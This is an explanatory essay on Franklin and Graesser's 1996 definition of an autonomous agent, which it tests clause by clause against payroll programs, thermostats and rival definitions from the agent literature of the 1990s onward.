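# Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent

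## What "agent" meant in computing in the mid-1990s

In computing, an agent is loosely a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them without someone directing each step. This description fits a mobile robot, but it doesn't clearly separate software agents from other programs, because every program takes input and produces output. In the 1990s, friends and new acquaintances often asked people who worked on agents how agents differed from ordinary programs. Franklin and Graesser made that question the title of their paper, *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, and answered it with a one-sentence definition of an autonomous agent. Roughly, such an agent is a system inside an environment that senses the environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in ways that affect what it will sense later.

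Stan Franklin took his doctorate in mathematics and worked in topology before turning to intelligent systems in the mid-1980s. Art Graesser is a psychologist. Both taught at the University of Memphis, where they helped to found the Institute for Intelligent Systems. They presented the paper at the third workshop on Agent Theories, Architectures and Languages, held in Budapest on 12 and 13 August 1996 alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The proceedings appeared the following January as *Intelligent Agents III. Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* (Müller, Wooldridge and Jennings, 1997). In *Academic World of Stan Franklin*, a collection of memories that Graesser, Kugele and Strain compiled after Franklin's death, Graesser names the paper as his favourite of the dozen or so he and Franklin wrote together. He gives its Google Scholar citation count as 4,600,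 which is high for a workshop paper.

### Software agents and the two senses of the word

Most software acts only when instructed. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, point out that when someone uses a word processor, the user is the only agent and makes everything happen by clicking buttons and choosing from menus. By the late 1980s, researchers were considering programs that would cooperate on a task as a human assistant does. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, imagined one that notices an email accepting your conference paper, consults several travel databases without prompting, and shows you the cheapest options. They did not expect such a program soon, though they cited a consultancy's forecast of a US$3.5 billion agent industry by 2000.

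A software agent is an agent that is a program and whose environment is a computer system or network. Its sensing and acting can be simple. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a description of the "softbot", or software robot, which acts by issuing Unix commands such as *mv*, which moves a file, or *compress*, which shrinks one. It senses by issuing commands such as *ls*, which lists the files in a directory.

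The assistant and the softbot illustrate two ordinary uses of the word "agent", and Franklin and Graesser find one or both of them behind the definitions then in circulation. In the first use, an agent is someone who acts or can act. In the second, an agent acts in place of someone else, with permission, as a travel agent does. Franklin and Graesser set out to define the first, because anyone who acts in place of another also acts, so the second use presupposes the first. This choice also lets them build on examples that don't act on anyone's behalf, including human beings, most other animals, a mobile robot called Herbert and the creatures of artificial life simulations. However, their definition leaves out permission and the person who grants it, which were central to what the makers of software assistants had in mind.

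In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, a survey that Franklin and Graesser cite, Wooldridge and Jennings had already warned that acting is a weak criterion by itself. They started from a dictionary definition of an agent as someone or something that exerts power or produces an effect, and added that an agent should act autonomously and rationally. Even with these additions, they found, one can consistently describe a transistor as an agent. They also had trouble with the notion of an action. In an example they borrowed from the philosopher John Searle, Gavrilo Princip pulled a trigger, fired a gun, killed an archduke and started a world war in 1914, and each of these seems an equally good description of what he did.

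Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that an analysis based on action would not work, and turned to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of an intentional system, one whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. On this account, an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs such attributions. One can call a light switch a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, but it does not qualify, because we understand the mechanism and attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. But this makes a system's status as an agent depend on how much the describer knows. A program might count as an agent for a baffled user and as machinery for the engineer who wrote it. Franklin and Graesser went back to action, so they had to find conditions strict enough to exclude devices like the transistor.

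### Ten definitions and a payroll program

Few in the field expected to agree on a definition. Carl Hewitt had remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of artificial intelligence. Wooldridge and Jennings, who report the remark, saw little harm in the disagreement as long as people were building useful systems, though they thought "agent" might become a "noise" term. Nwana (1996), in *What is an agent?*, saw no chance of a consensus, partly because the word is also in everyday use, as in "travel agent". On the software agents mailing list, some contributors had proposed that the definition include a financial or legal element, and others derided the idea. The proposal is less odd than it sounds, because it takes the second everyday sense of the word literally.

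Franklin and Graesser collected ten definitions, plus a list of frequently asked questions from that same mailing list. They suspected that each author had based the definition on particular examples, and said that they had done the same. Apple's definition supports this. *KidSim* (Smith, Cypher and Spohrer, 1994) describes a tool kit with which children build simulations. Its agents are characters on a game board, such as a monkey that a child teaches to jump over rocks. The paper defines an agent as a persistent software entity with a specific purpose, which is a fair description of the monkey, and notes that this definition is by no means universally accepted.

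Franklin and Graesser test the definitions against a payroll program, a clear case of ordinary software. Someone runs it, and it reads the records, calculates the pay and stops. A definition meant to separate agents from programs should exclude it without also excluding agents.

The broadest definition in the survey comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook, which almost 200 colleges and universities used in 1995. It counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors (the parts that act, such as hands or motors). Franklin and Graesser point out that this can include every program, because the definition doesn't specify what counts as an environment, perceiving or acting. If the environment is whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, then receiving input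 can count as perceiving and producing output as acting. The payroll program is then an agent, since it receives records from its environment and delivers payments to it, and the same reasoning applies to every other program. Distinguishing agents from programs therefore requires a narrower definition of at least one of environment, sensing and acting.

Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab gave a narrower definition, in which autonomous agents sense and act autonomously in a complex, dynamic environment and so achieve the goals or tasks they were designed for. Franklin and Graesser call the addition of goals crucial, but they are not sure it excludes the payroll program. The program has a task, and a large firm's staff records do change from month to month. Whether the program qualifies therefore depends mostly on the word "autonomously", which the definition doesn't explain.

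IBM's white paper on agents draws on the second everyday sense. Its agents do jobs for a person or for other software, have "some degree of independence or autonomy", and draw on some knowledge of what the user wants. Franklin and Graesser ask whether anyone would stretch that degree of independence to cover a payroll program, and whether it would matter if the program called itself on a certain day of each month. A line in a scheduling file would give the program some independence, since nobody would need to start it, but it would do the same calculations as before.

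Wooldridge and Jennings ask for more. In what they call the weak notion of agency, a computer system must have four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
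- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

(A stronger notion, common in artificial intelligence, adds mental concepts such as belief, intention and obligation.) Franklin and Graesser respond by imagining the payroll program with a graphical interface and a "decidedly primitive" communication language, and they ask, without answering, whether it would then be an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings allow a user behind a graphical interface to count as an agent's environment, so these additions would bring the program closer to having two of the four properties. Initiative would be the hardest for it to imitate. Requiring a communication language is also a problem because it excludes a robot that works alone.

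Persistence, from the KidSim definition, looks like a more promising way to separate an agent from a payroll program. Smith and colleagues introduced it to distinguish agents from subroutines, the parts of a program that run when called and then hand back control. Franklin and Graesser single out persistence as new and important but doubt that an agent needs a special purpose. However, Wooldridge and Jennings quote the researchers Michael Genesereth and Steven Ketchpel, who held that an agent can be as simple as a subroutine but is typically larger, with some persistent control.

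The remaining definitions exclude the payroll program by setting demanding requirements. Michael Coen, at the MIT AI Lab, required agents to engage in dialogue and negotiate, which would exclude almost all standard programs. Lenny Foner wanted an agent to be trustworthy and to cope gracefully when it and its user misunderstand each other. José Brustoloni required purposeful action "in the real world", which excluded the payroll program and also every software agent. The mailing list's compilers declined to give an authoritative definition and instead listed ten attributes often found in agents, from autonomy to mobility between machines. Several of these would exclude the payroll program, but the list does not specify how many a system needs to count as an agent.

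The payroll test has limits as an argument, because Franklin and Graesser mostly pose it as a question, and a defender of any of these definitions could answer it by tightening a word. It does show how much each definition depends on terms such as "autonomous" and "independence". Michael Wooldridge later used the same example in *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter, where he names payroll processing as a job for which an obedient, unimaginative program is entirely acceptable, and contrasts it with systems that must decide for themselves what to do. He too reports that no definition is universally accepted, and his own is less demanding than the four properties were. He defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in an environment and capable of autonomous action there to meet its design objectives. He uses reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability to define *intelligent*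 agents, a narrower class.

### A tool for analysis or a dividing line

Russell and Norvig would not have objected to the point that their definition counts every program as an agent. In the same chapter, they treat the square-root function of a pocket calculator as an agent. Its percepts are keystrokes, its action is to display a number, and a few lines of code compute the answer using Newton's method. They also count a clock as an agent, though a "degenerate" one because it perceives nothing. They write that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems" and does not divide the world absolutely into agents and non-agents. They kept the remark in a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*.

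A very broad notion of "agent" suits Russell and Norvig's purpose. They want to design systems that act well, so they need a vocabulary in which an outside observer can set a measure of success and judge any system by it. They distinguish between agents later, when they ask whether an agent is rational or how autonomous it is. By autonomy they mean something stronger than freedom from human control. A system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience, and not only the knowledge its designer built in, determines what it does. However, their broad notion of "agent" is useless for explaining how agents differ from programs.

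Franklin and Graesser quote the remark about a tool with approval and say that they normally avoid telling people how to use a word. In their view, concepts that apply to the real world have fuzzy edges, and only mathematical concepts have sharp ones, because they are free of content. They still propose a "mathematical style" definition, "knowing full well that it must fail around the edges", because defining the broadest class of autonomous agents would give researchers a common starting point. Researchers could then add restrictions for the narrower kinds they cared about and discuss agents with less confusion. A strange case at the boundary therefore does not refute the definition, but failing to exclude something as ordinary as the payroll program would.

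### The two versions of the paper

Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) exists in two versions, an early text on the web and a longer published chapter (pages 21 to 35 of the proceedings). The defining sentence is the same in both, but the claims around it differ.

The early text uses "agent" and "autonomous agent" interchangeably. Its aim is to find "the essence of being an agent" in a definition that covers as wide a range of agents as possible. In the chapter, Franklin and Graesser narrow that aim to autonomous agents and add a paragraph explaining that they use "agent" as shorthand for "autonomous agent", the term they intend to define. They never define "agent" on its own, and they contrast their approach with that of Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, who first define an agent and then pick out the autonomous ones.

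The change is relevant to the question in the title. In the early text a payroll program "is not an agent", but in the chapter it is not an autonomous agent, so someone could still call it a weaker sort of agent. The chapter also has a new passage on why a definition of autonomous agents doesn't need the word "autonomy", and a new section on how to describe an agent. Franklin and Graesser wrote that section after Charles Petrie pressed for a definition that people could apply, during the workshop's panel discussion.

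## The definition, clause by clause

Franklin and Graesser built their definition by asking what people, most other animals, robots such as Herbert, artificial-life creatures and software agents have in common. (They say "most" because of the sea squirt, which acts for only part of its life.) Each is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on. Each keeps doing so for a while: a software agent typically runs until it stops itself, and an artificial creature often runs until something eats it. Each has an agenda, which comes from evolution in animals and from a designer in software. What each does now may change what it senses later.

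Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is inside an environment and part of it, and that over time senses that environment and acts on it "in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to effect what it senses" later. The quoted words are the hardest to interpret, but the plainer clauses before them need some attention too.

### Environment, sensing and acting

A system is an agent only relative to some environment. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot whose only sensors are visual. It may be an agent in a lit room, but the same robot isn't one in an environment without light. Russell and Norvig's definition is looser because it covers anything that someone *can view* as perceiving and acting. Franklin and Graesser take this to mean that some environment must exist in which the thing is an agent. On that reading, the robot is still an agent in the dark as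 long as there could be a lit room somewhere.

A system's environment is roughly whatever it can sense and affect, so this clause excludes little by itself. In a follow-up paper, *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, Franklin (1997) notes that for most of us the environment leaves out subatomic particles and the stars of distant galaxies. For a thermostat, it consists of a single variable, the temperature.

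The definition also assumes that we know where the system ends. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde pointed out in *Defining Agency* (2009) that an observer can group a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp into a "workplace" system, though nothing in those objects holds them together. Unlike Franklin and Graesser, they require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, as a living cell does by producing its own membrane.

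Franklin and Graesser don't define sensing or acting, and they grant that a payroll program could be described as sensing through its input and acting through its output. Franklin is stricter in the follow-up. He writes that an action changes the state of an environment, but so does the motion of a planet, which isn't an action. When a hammer drives in a nail, the carpenter acts and the hammer is an instrument. Likewise, the user of a payroll program acts and the program is an instrument, whereas a thermostat does act, to keep the temperature within a range. These verdicts are plausible, but Franklin adds that only autonomous agents produce actions in his sense. This makes the account circular, because we would need to know whether something is an agent before we could decide whether it acts. Barandiaran and colleagues quote Franklin and Graesser's definition alongside several others and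 complain that most of them rely on undefined notions of this kind.

### Over time

An autonomous agent must have temporal continuity, which means it keeps running rather than executing once and stopping. Franklin and Graesser say a payroll program lacks this because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. For the same reasons as the payroll program, they say, a spell checker attached to a word processor is typically not an agent, but one that watched the user type and corrected mistakes on the fly "might well be" one. Both spell checkers could use the same dictionary and fix the same mistakes, so the task doesn't make a program an agent. But one can specify a task that only an agent could do, for instance by requiring each mistake to disappear as soon as the user makes it.

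The two checkers differ mainly in whether they run continuously, because a checker that the user starts from a menu also changes the text and reads the changed text the next time it runs.

It is unclear how long an agent must keep running, but it can be idle at times. Sumpy, a program from Franklin's group that compresses and backs up files on a Unix system, puts itself to sleep when the system is busy and still counts as an agent. The payroll program is different because once it has finished, something else has to start it.

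### Whose agenda

The definition uses the word "autonomous" only in the term being defined. Franklin and Graesser consider it unnecessary elsewhere because a system that pursues its own agenda is already acting autonomously. Whether a system counts as autonomous therefore depends largely on what makes an agenda its own.

Franklin traces agendas back to drives, the sources of motivation that evolution or a designer builds into an agent. Drives give rise to goals, each describing a specific state of the environment, and goals branch into subgoals. He pictures the motivations of a complex agent as a forest in which every tree has a drive at its root, and the leaves make up the agenda. One of his examples is Virtual Mattie, a clerical program that exchanges emails with seminar organisers. Its drive to get seminar announcements out on time could lead to the goal of announcing Friday's talk and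 the subgoal of finding out the talk's title.

Virtual Mattie's architecture explicitly represents its six or so drives. A thermostat's only drive, to keep the temperature within a range, is just part of its wiring. Franklin still counts it as a drive, but acknowledges that his statement of such a drive describes a straightforward causal mechanism.

It is generous to count a mechanism that reliably produces a result as a drive, because a payroll program would then have a drive to pay the staff. Franklin answers that the program is its user's instrument, but one could equally call a thermostat the householder's instrument for heating the house. The difference seems to be that the thermostat, once set, keeps measuring and switching without further prompting. This is temporal continuity again, and it has little to do with whose agenda the thermostat serves.

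In a passage added for the published chapter, Franklin and Graesser imagine an agent whose single drive is to do what George tells him. Consulting George and then doing what George said both serve that drive, so the agent is acting autonomously in pursuit of his own agenda, even though George chooses every task. Franklin and Graesser place him on the fuzzy boundary of their notion of an autonomous agent and call him "quite useless", although an assistant that follows instructions can be useful.

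The word "own" still excludes a radio-controlled toy car, which merely receives commands, whereas George's agent has a drive that sends him to ask for them. But by the same reasoning, a Unix shell, the program that executes the commands a user types, should be an autonomous agent, or at least a boundary case. It prompts the user, waits, carries out the command and prompts again for as long as the session lasts, and its commands change files that later commands read. Like George's agent, it would have a drive to do what it is told. If obedience can be a system's own agenda, "own" requires only that something inside the system keeps it going, wherever its goals come from.

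Luck and d'Inverno require more of an autonomous agent than Franklin and Graesser do. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995) distinguishes objects, agents and autonomous agents. A coffee cup is an object, but while it holds someone's coffee it is also an agent, because it serves that person's goal. An autonomous agent generates its own goals from its motivations. For example, a factory robot that normally fits tyres to cars may replace that goal with a new one, recharging its batteries, when its power runs low. Luck and d'Inverno's later paper *Autonomy* cites the phrase "its own agenda" to support their view that autonomous agents also select among goals and decide whether to adopt other people's. The phrase supports that view less than they suggest. Both accounts allow a designer to supply the motivations, but a thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition even though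 it never generates a new goal or chooses between two.

Barandiaran and colleagues go further and require the system itself to generate the norms by which its actions succeed or fail. A bacterium that swims towards food meets this requirement because its movements help keep it alive. A thermostat presumably doesn't, since a cold room is a failure only for the people in it. Their requirement gives "own" a clear meaning but excludes most of the software that Franklin and Graesser wanted to cover.

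Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, objects to calling a whole agent autonomous. People don't control all their actions or internal states, yet nobody seriously doubts that they have some autonomy. Sanchis would instead ask what an agent is autonomous about. He built a program that moved between Linux machines collecting the names of logged-in users, and it chose how to travel partly at random. He calls it autonomous with regard to mobility but not perception, because it could perceive in only one way. His point about control is a stronger objection to Wooldridge and Jennings, who require some control over internal state, than to Franklin and Graesser, who don't mention it. It also isn't obvious that a random choice is any more the program's own than a fixed one.

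### Affecting what it senses later

The last clause, called the feedback condition here, requires an agent's actions to affect what it later senses. Franklin and Graesser write "effect" where most people would write "affect". Their other reason for excluding the payroll program is that its output would not normally affect its later input.

Franklin and Graesser don't consider ordinary payroll programs that read their own earlier output. Suppose a firm collects pension contributions only on the first $50,000 of an employee's pay each year, and someone earns $6,000 a month. The payroll program writes the employee's year-to-date pay to a file each month and reads it back the next. In September it reads the $48,000 it wrote in August, so it takes contributions on only $2,000 of that month's pay. Its earlier output has changed both its input and what it does.

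One reply is that the file is the program's memory, and therefore part of the system rather than its environment. That is reasonable, but whether the program passes then depends on where someone draws the boundary between the two. It would be safer to exclude the program for lacking temporal continuity, since it still stops after each run, and Franklin and Graesser say only that most ordinary programs fail one or both of these tests. But a programmer could provide continuity as well, with a loop that waits until the last day of each month. The only objection left would be that the program has no agenda of its own, and the George example has already weakened that clause. So the definition excludes the usual payroll program, but small changes could make it pass.

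The feedback condition also has two readings. On the causal reading, an agent's actions need only make some difference to what it senses later. On the purposive reading, the agent acts *in order to* make that difference, which is what "so as to" normally means. Someone walking to the baker's sees a different bit of street at every step. This satisfies the causal reading but not the purposive one, because the person isn't walking in order to change the view.

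Franklin and Graesser support the causal reading. They write that each of their example agents acts so that its current actions "may effect its later sensing", and they restate this as affecting its environment. Franklin later sets a slightly stronger requirement, that the agent be "structurally coupled" to its environment, a term he takes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. He means that the agent's mechanisms fit its surroundings, so that it senses what is relevant to its needs and can act to meet them. The agent doesn't have to choose each action for its effect on its senses.

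The purposive reading needs a way to distinguish the effects a system seeks from side effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In its example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If we reverse the odds and the mouse learns of this, it will head left, so it is an agent.

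Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat alone passes the causal reading but fails this version of the purposive one. The payroll program would fail too, since it wouldn't adapt. But Franklin and Graesser don't require adaptation, and they let designers supply an agent's purposes. If designers can supply the purpose here too, the file of totals satisfies even the purposive reading, because the programmer put it there for the program to read back.

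Just before the definition, Franklin and Graesser remark that none of their examples requires another entity to feed it input, or to interpret and use its output. This condition would be a simpler way to exclude the payroll program, since someone typically has to enter the hours and someone has to act on the results. Yet they leave it out of the definition and don't explain why. Including it would count against George's agent, which can do nothing until George speaks, and Virtual Mattie, which senses only incoming email, most of it presumably from people. It would also count against software assistants in general, because they produce output for someone to use.

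### Thermostats and bacteria

Franklin and Graesser point out that their definition covers both humans and thermostats. Humans and some animals are at the high end, with several senses, many possible actions and drives that conflict. A thermostat is at the other extreme. It senses one or two things at most, can do only one thing and has an "absurdly simple" control mechanism, but it satisfies every clause, as does a bacterium. A class this broad may be unable to tell us much about either people or thermostats. Franklin and Graesser largely agree, calling it "too large to be useful as is", and write that researchers can get useful narrower classes by adding requirements, such as an ability to learn.

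This is a fair reply, since Franklin and Graesser set out to define the broadest class of agents. A household thermostat isn't a program, so counting it as an agent doesn't undermine the distinction between agents and programs in the paper's title. A short script that checks a disk every minute and deletes temporary files when the disk is nearly full is a more awkward case. It senses, acts, keeps running and changes its own next reading, so it also meets the definition. Even very simple programs can therefore be agents, and whether a program qualifies has little to do with how sophisticated it is.

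Two later works disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, though not about how it operates. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, accepts it as an agent with embedded preferences, and notes that an agent's preferences are often its designer's. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives it partial credit for feedback, because it senses the effect of its own switching, but denies that it is an agent, on the grounds that it only compares the temperature with a setpoint and never appraises the significance of what it senses.

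### Agency as ascription

Perhaps, then, the disagreement is about how to describe thermostats. Jeffrey Bradshaw takes this view in his introduction to the 1997 collection *Software Agents*, where he treats agency as something a person attributes to a system, which no list of properties can settle. In another chapter, *An Overview of Agent-Oriented Programming*, Shoham defines an agent as an entity whose state someone views as consisting of beliefs, capabilities, choices, commitments and the like. Agenthood is therefore "in the mind of the programmer", and anything can be described in this way, though doing so isn't always useful.

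The cooperative light switch, which Wooldridge and Jennings ruled out as an agent, was Shoham's example, from 1989. He quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who distinguished whether ascribing mental qualities to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. Ascribing them is most straightforward for machines we understand, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. Shoham also wanted to design systems in terms of mental qualities. In one of his scenarios, a welding robot called Calvin promises to weld ten car bodies and refuses a painting job because it doesn't know how to paint.

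In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that before we can say whether something is an agent, we have to choose where its boundary lies, which variables to consider as causes of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame, and hold that they are arbitrary. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has, in some frame, the goal of setting it to 20°. The payroll program's file of totals illustrates their point about boundaries. But they leave open how to select a frame, and some frames are surely worse than others. Attributing a goal to the broken thermostat, for example, tells us only that it is stuck. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the objection that agency would then be a property of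 a perspective and not an objective feature of a system, which Abel and colleagues would presumably accept.

The ascription view explains why people can agree on all the facts about a thermostat and still disagree about whether it is an agent. It also explains why talk of beliefs and wants seems natural for complicated systems but silly for a light switch. It is less helpful with the two spell checkers. A programmer may understand both completely, yet one waits for a command while the other keeps reading and correcting the text. Franklin and Graesser pick out differences of this kind, which a designer can build in or leave out, though their wording, as Petrie complained, gives no objective test. Their approach also separates the light switch from the thermostat, which we understand equally well. Passing current doesn't affect the switch's next input, whereas the thermostat's heater changes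 the next temperature the thermostat reads.

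## Describing and classifying agents

Franklin and Graesser called their definition formal. In *Agent-Based Engineering, the Web, and Intelligence* (1996), Petrie objected that no mathematician would recognise it as formal, and that the phrase "senses in the future" is too open to interpretation to be objective. He praised Franklin and Graesser's survey and their attention to autonomy, but complained that they equated being an agent with being autonomous. Franklin replied in June 1996 that he and Graesser had defined only autonomous agents and that other kinds of agent might exist.

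Petrie also wanted an objective test for autonomy, but nobody had one. An expert system, which answers specialist questions from stored knowledge, can run continuously and take queries over the internet. Petrie was confident that such a system isn't autonomous, but asked how he knew that and what difference it would make to software design. He was also unimpressed by programs that start themselves. He compared one search service of the time, which updated its results on a schedule that the user set, to an automatic timer in a house.

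### Petrie's message test

Petrie himself proposed identifying agents by how they communicate. His "typed-message agents" belong to a community whose members must exchange messages to complete a task. They use a shared protocol such as KQML, in which message types (Petrie's examples include "Sorry" and "Subscribe") keep their meaning across applications. They must also communicate as peers, so any of them can start an exchange. In a client/server arrangement, by contrast, the server sends one reply to each request and no other messages. Petrie doesn't count a program as an agent if it could do its part of the task equally well under that restriction.

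Petrie's example is a printer daemon, a background program that handles print requests. Suppose you send it a file and it replies that it can't print the file. This reply may be unexpected and helpful, but any server could have sent it. Now suppose the daemon also records that it failed because the file was on a remote machine that was down. The next day the machine comes back up, and the daemon sends a message asking whether you still want the file printed. Petrie thinks this daemon is much closer to an agent, because it sent an unprompted message that was relevant to an earlier request.

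Anyone with a log of the messages can check whether a program does this, which makes it easier to check than whether the program has its own agenda. The test also matters to designers. In one demonstration, a travel-planning agent sent several messages over the web, and the web's standard protocol lost them because it allowed only one reply per request.

Petrie's test covers far fewer systems than Franklin and Graesser wanted. It excludes a robot that works alone and a printer daemon, which probably meets their definition because it runs all the time, reads a queue of jobs, prints them and so changes the queue it reads next. Petrie acknowledged that his definition might suit only engineering agents. He claimed that volunteering messages was necessary for autonomy but did not claim it was sufficient, and he noticed that some databases would pass although most people consider them too simple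 to be agents. He also made agency a matter of degree, depending on how far a program collaborates through volunteered messages, so his definition has borderline cases too, though they concern something people can observe.

### The five-part description

Franklin and Graesser answered Petrie in the published chapter with "a start in the direction of" an operational definition, one that people could use to tell whether something is an agent. To describe an autonomous agent, they write, describe five things:

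- its environment;
- its sensing capabilities, which may be passive, like most human hearing, or active, like a program that must issue a command to find out what is in a directory;
- its actions, which start from a built-in set of primitive ones and can combine into longer sequences;
- its drives, which may reinforce one another or conflict;
- its action selection architecture, the mechanism that decides what to do next and starts doing it.

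Franklin and Graesser describe the environment as a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states with a rule for getting from one to the next. Let X be the set of all possible states and E(t) the state at time t. The rule T: X → X updates the state. If time moves in steps, E(t+1) = T(E(t)). Time can also be continuous, and the rule can involve chance. When the environment contains one agent, A: X → X stands for the changes the agent makes and P: X → X for all other changes. Together, A and P make up T. With several agents, each has its own A.

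Franklin and Graesser don't specify how A and P combine. The simplest option is to let the agent act and then let everything else respond, so that T(x) = P(A(x)).

They write what the agent senses at time t as S(A, t) = P(E(t)). Here P is a projection, a function that keeps some of the variables in the state and drops the others, because an agent's sensors return only part of its environment. Reading it as the earlier P would wrongly imply that agents sense what the world is about to become, so it is clearer to call the projection π and write what the agent senses as π(E(t)).

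The chapter contains no worked example, but a thermostat with invented numbers can supply one. Suppose the thermostat turns a heater on when the room is below 19 °C, turns it off when the room is above 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it alone. The room gains 1 °C per step with the heater on and loses 0.5 °C per step with it off. If the room starts at 20 °C with the heater off, this happens:

| Step | Temperature sensed (°C) | Thermostat's action | Next temperature (°C) |
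|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | leaves heater off | 19.5 |
| 1 | 19.5 | leaves heater off | 19.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | leaves heater off | 18.5 |
| 3 | 18.5 | turns heater on | 19.5 |
| 4 | 19.5 | leaves heater on | 20.5 |
| 5 | 20.5 | leaves heater on | 21.5 |
| 6 | 21.5 | turns heater off | 21.0 |
| 7 | 21.0 | leaves heater off | 20.5 |
| 8 | 20.5 | leaves heater off | 20.0 |

At step 9 the room is back at 20 °C with the heater off, and the cycle repeats.

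The room is at 19.5 °C at both step 1 and step 4, but it then cools in one case and warms in the other, so the state E(t) has to include the heater's setting as well as the temperature. Franklin describes a thermostat's environment with the temperature alone, which is all this thermostat senses but isn't enough to predict what happens next. With both variables in the state, A changes only the setting, P changes only the temperature, and π keeps the temperature and drops the setting. The thermostat's drive is to keep the room between 19 and 21 °C, and its action selection is the pair of thresholds.

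The example also partly answers Petrie's complaint about "senses in the future". If the heater had stayed off at step 3, the thermostat would have sensed 18.0 °C at step 4 instead of 19.5 °C. In general, a system meets the causal reading of the feedback condition if a different action at one time would change π(E(t)) at some later time. Franklin and Graesser don't state the condition this way, but their notation makes it possible to do so. Two people who agree on X, A, P and π should also agree on whether a system meets the condition. They could still disagree about what to include in X, or where the agent ends and the rest of its environment begins.

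### Description or test?

Franklin and Graesser write that we should be able to describe any autonomous agent using the scheme's five items. It doesn't follow that everything we can describe this way is an autonomous agent. We could fill in all five items for the payroll program, including a drive to pay the staff. But Franklin and Graesser exclude it because it lacks temporal continuity and fails the feedback condition, and neither requirement is among the five items.

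One could add both requirements to the list, but drives would remain a problem because they don't appear in the mathematics. The function A describes the changes an agent makes but not their purpose. Two identical thermostats have the same A even if one was installed to keep people comfortable and the other to test how long a heater lasts when it switches on and off all day. Franklin and Graesser allow an observer to infer a drive from the causal relations between an agent's parts, but the two thermostats share those relations too. So the scheme doesn't provide the objective test of autonomy that Petrie asked for.

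It is more useful to someone designing an agent. Franklin later observed that designers tend to build drives into their agents without documenting them and, apparently, without thinking about them. Having to list the drives would at least make a designer notice when two of them conflict.

### Nine properties

Since the definition covers so many things, Franklin and Graesser also wanted ways to divide agents into narrower classes. They took nine properties from the definitions they had surveyed:

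| Property | Meaning | Every autonomous agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | responds in good time to changes in the environment | yes |
| Autonomous | controls its own actions | yes |
| Goal-oriented | does not simply act in response to the environment | yes |
| Temporally continuous | runs continuously | yes |
| Communicative | communicates with other agents, perhaps including people | optional |
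| Learning | changes its behaviour on the basis of experience | optional |
| Mobile | can move itself from one machine to another | optional |
| Flexible | does not follow a script | optional |
| Character | has a believable personality and emotional state | optional |

Five optional properties give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Sixteen of these include mobility, and eight of those also include learning. Classes therefore nest without anyone having to design a hierarchy.

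In the published chapter, Franklin and Graesser also warn that the four compulsory properties aren't together equivalent to their definition. They don't explain why, but the properties obviously omit the feedback condition. An earthquake alarm can run continuously and respond promptly to tremors, and if a thermostat has goals, the alarm presumably has the goal of warning people. But its warnings don't change the tremors it senses later.

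Franklin and Graesser's entry for "goal-oriented" excludes agents that only respond to their environment. This conflicts with their claim that every autonomous agent is goal-oriented, since they count thermostats as autonomous agents and a thermostat seems only to respond to its environment. They also explicitly allow agents that react without consulting an internal model. The entry's wording comes almost directly from Wooldridge and Jennings's pro-activeness requirement. It suits a definition meant to be demanding, but not one that admits thermostats.

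The thermostat in the example does different things at the same temperature, so its behaviour doesn't depend only on what it senses. This could justify the entry, but only for thermostats with two thresholds. With a single threshold, a thermostat's behaviour would depend only on the temperature, and nothing in the definition suggests that it would stop being an agent. Alternatively, "simply" could mean "without serving any drive", in which case the thermostat would qualify because its responses keep the room within a range. This reading fits the rest of the chapter better, though "a goal-oriented agent acts to serve a drive" would have been clearer. Initiative could then be a tenth, optional property.

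### A tree or a set of features

The chapter's subtitle promises a taxonomy, and Franklin and Graesser begin one modelled on biology, in which living things divide into kingdoms, then phyla, then classes:

- biological agents
- robotic agents
- computational agents
  - software agents
    - task-specific agents
    - entertainment agents
    - viruses
  - artificial-life agents

Franklin and Graesser call this a natural-kinds taxonomy, meaning that its divisions should match ones that already exist, not just be convenient. Their evidence for the top level is that people in every culture, including very young children, readily distinguish living organisms, artefacts and abstract concepts. This supports separating animals from robots, but it is weaker support for making computational agents a third kingdom, because a program that tidies a disk is as much an artefact as a robot is.

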